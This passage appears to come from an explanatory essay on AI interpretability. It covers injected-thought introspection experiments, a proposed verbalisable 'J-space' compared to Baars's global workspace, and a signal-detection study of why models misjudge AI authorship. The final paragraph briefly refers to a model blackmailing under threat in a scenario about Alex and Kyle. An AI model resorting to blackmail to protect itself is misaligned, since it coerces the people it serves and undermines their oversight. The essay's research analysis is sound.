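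Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an injected pattern about one time in five, and they raised no false alarms in runs without an injection. When researchers injected the pattern for capital letters, the model reported what seemed to be an inserted thought about shouting, according to MeteoWeb's *I modelli di intelligenza artificiale avvertono quando qualcosa cambia dentro di loro* (2026).

The false-alarm rate matters because a model that claimed to notice an injection in 20% of all runs, regardless of its internal state, would do just as well on the runs with one. Finding no false alarms in the experiment doesn't mean that the model never has them. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3%, for example, would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 100 runs without an injection. An injection might also make a model more inclined to say yes to any question, which researchers can check by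 asking it questions whose answer is obviously no.

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some researchers link human introspection closely to consciousness, while others regard it as an elaborate illusion. Lindsey's experiment avoids that dispute by testing only whether a model's report matches the pattern he injected. But a report can match without introspection. An injected pattern for bread makes words about bread more likely, so a model that has to name its thought will tend to say "bread" whether or not it has observed anything.

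The linguist Kyle Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman separated noticing an injected concept from naming it. In MeteoWeb's account, models that named the wrong concept didn't guess something close to the right one. After an injection of "denim", for instance, a model kept saying "apple". But models could still tell that something had changed when the researchers deliberately made them worse at naming it. This suggests that one process registers that the network's activity is unusual and a separate process guesses at a cause. If so, a meaningless disturbance of a similar size might set off the first process just as well as a concept does.

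David Cox, who leads research on foundational AI at IBM, told Brodsky that he wasn't entirely surprised, since some ability to monitor its own processing could help a model do its job. His colleague Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy hoped that a model able to recognise a bad thought could be stopped before passing it to the user. Mahowald and Lederman's results make this look harder, because a model that notices a change without knowing what it is can't tell a bad thought from a harmless one.

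### Does a language model have a workspace?

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues described what they call the J-space. Laubrock summarises it as a small part of a model's representations that the model can put into words and whose content depends on post-training. The "half way" in the counting experiment Mint reported is a good example of such content, because Claude could have said it but didn't.

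Such a space can be compared to the global workspace, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In his theory, many specialised mental processes work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. They compete for a workspace that can hold very little at a time. Whatever enters it becomes available to all the processes, so a person who notices a smell of smoke can talk about it, remember it and decide to leave the building. Many researchers also think this availability makes information conscious.

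In this theory, a workspace must have limited room, competition to get in and effects on many different processes, as well as contents that can be put into words. These widespread effects are hard to test for in a transformer, because each layer adds its results to a common stream that all later layers can read. Almost everything in the network is therefore widely available, including information that never affects an answer. To show that the J-space is special, researchers would have to find that placing a concept in it changes planning, memory and unrelated decisions, and that an equally strong representation elsewhere doesn't. They would also want evidence that adding a second concept tends to push out the first.

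The reasoning may also be circular. If researchers define the space by its influence on words, we should expect its contents to be expressible in words. The comparison is more useful as a source of experiments than as evidence of consciousness. Treating it as such evidence would require accepting Baars's theory as well as finding a workspace.

### When a judgement doesn't reach the answer

Laubrock's study of authorship gives the most fully tested account of what happens between a representation and a psychological report. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote short German chat messages in the style of students. They later judged whether these messages and the students' own were written by a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. People did much better in a separate experiment.

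A model could fail in this way because it is reluctant to say "AI" or because it can't tell the two kinds of text apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these explanations with the formula

*d*′ = z(share of AI texts called AI) − z(share of human texts called AI)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a model calls 69% of AI texts and 50% of human texts AI. Its *d*′ is then 0.5. A model that is merely more reluctant to say "AI" would lower both shares and could keep the same *d*′. Across the six families of open models in the main study, post-training lowered *d*′ by 0.34 on average. In the example, this would reduce the 69% to 56% while the 50% stayed the same. In some cases *d*′ was below zero, so the model was more likely to call a human text AI than an AI text. Reluctance can't explain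 that.

For the stages in between, Laubrock adapts Egon Brunswik's lens model of human judgement. The network first has to encode the relevant cues in a text and then use them to produce an answer. Probes showed that the models had encoded the difference between human and AI texts well, so the main problem was the second stage. In two models whose developers had saved several versions during post-training, the change happened when the model learned to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another and found that the early layers were mainly responsible, which is surprising if post-training is thought to change only a model's surface style.

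An experiment with the training data supports this account. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training examples. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it began to label AI-written chat messages as human and human-written ones as AI. Its judgements of chats followed those of a probe trained only on news, presumably because some cues that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats.

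This explanation requires only a second stage that uses the cues in the wrong way, not a model that knows who wrote a message and hides it. It seems to apply beyond authorship, since it also covers the negated statements that post-training helped models judge correctly. A third test, on whether hotel reviews were genuine, was less conclusive. Nobody else can repeat the authorship study in full, because the German texts can't be shared.

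### Which cases have a tested middle step?

| Case | Where researchers started | Cognitive step | How widely it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperation | Words for emotions | Not specified | Several tasks, one model |
| Jealousy | Two appraisals from psychology | Specified, but tested only as a sum | Eight models, invented stories |
| Toxic persona | Changes in the network after training | Inference about character, proposed but not tested | Similar behaviour after several kinds of bad training |
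| Injected thoughts | Patterns that researchers added | Noticing and naming, partly tested | Claude models and follow-up studies |
| J-space | What a model can put into words | A workspace, with several features still to test | Not yet clear |
| Authorship | A theory of human judgement | Encoding and reading out, both tested | Six model families, with different effects in different tasks |

Emotion and character show the most dramatic effects on behaviour, but researchers know least about the steps that lead to those effects. This is partly because steering makes it easy to skip those steps. A researcher needs only a set of texts that differ in some psychological respect, and can name the resulting direction after that difference. Laubrock, by contrast, needed a theory of judgement before he could ask at which stage a judgement went wrong.

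Researchers could combine the methods. Psychologists associate desperation with certain appraisals, such as how serious the threat is, how soon it will arrive and whether there is any acceptable way out. Researchers could vary each of these three separately in the story about Alex and Kyle and check whether the "desperate" direction responds as the theory predicts. They could also change the model's internal estimate of one of them and check whether both the direction's activity and the rate of blackmail change.
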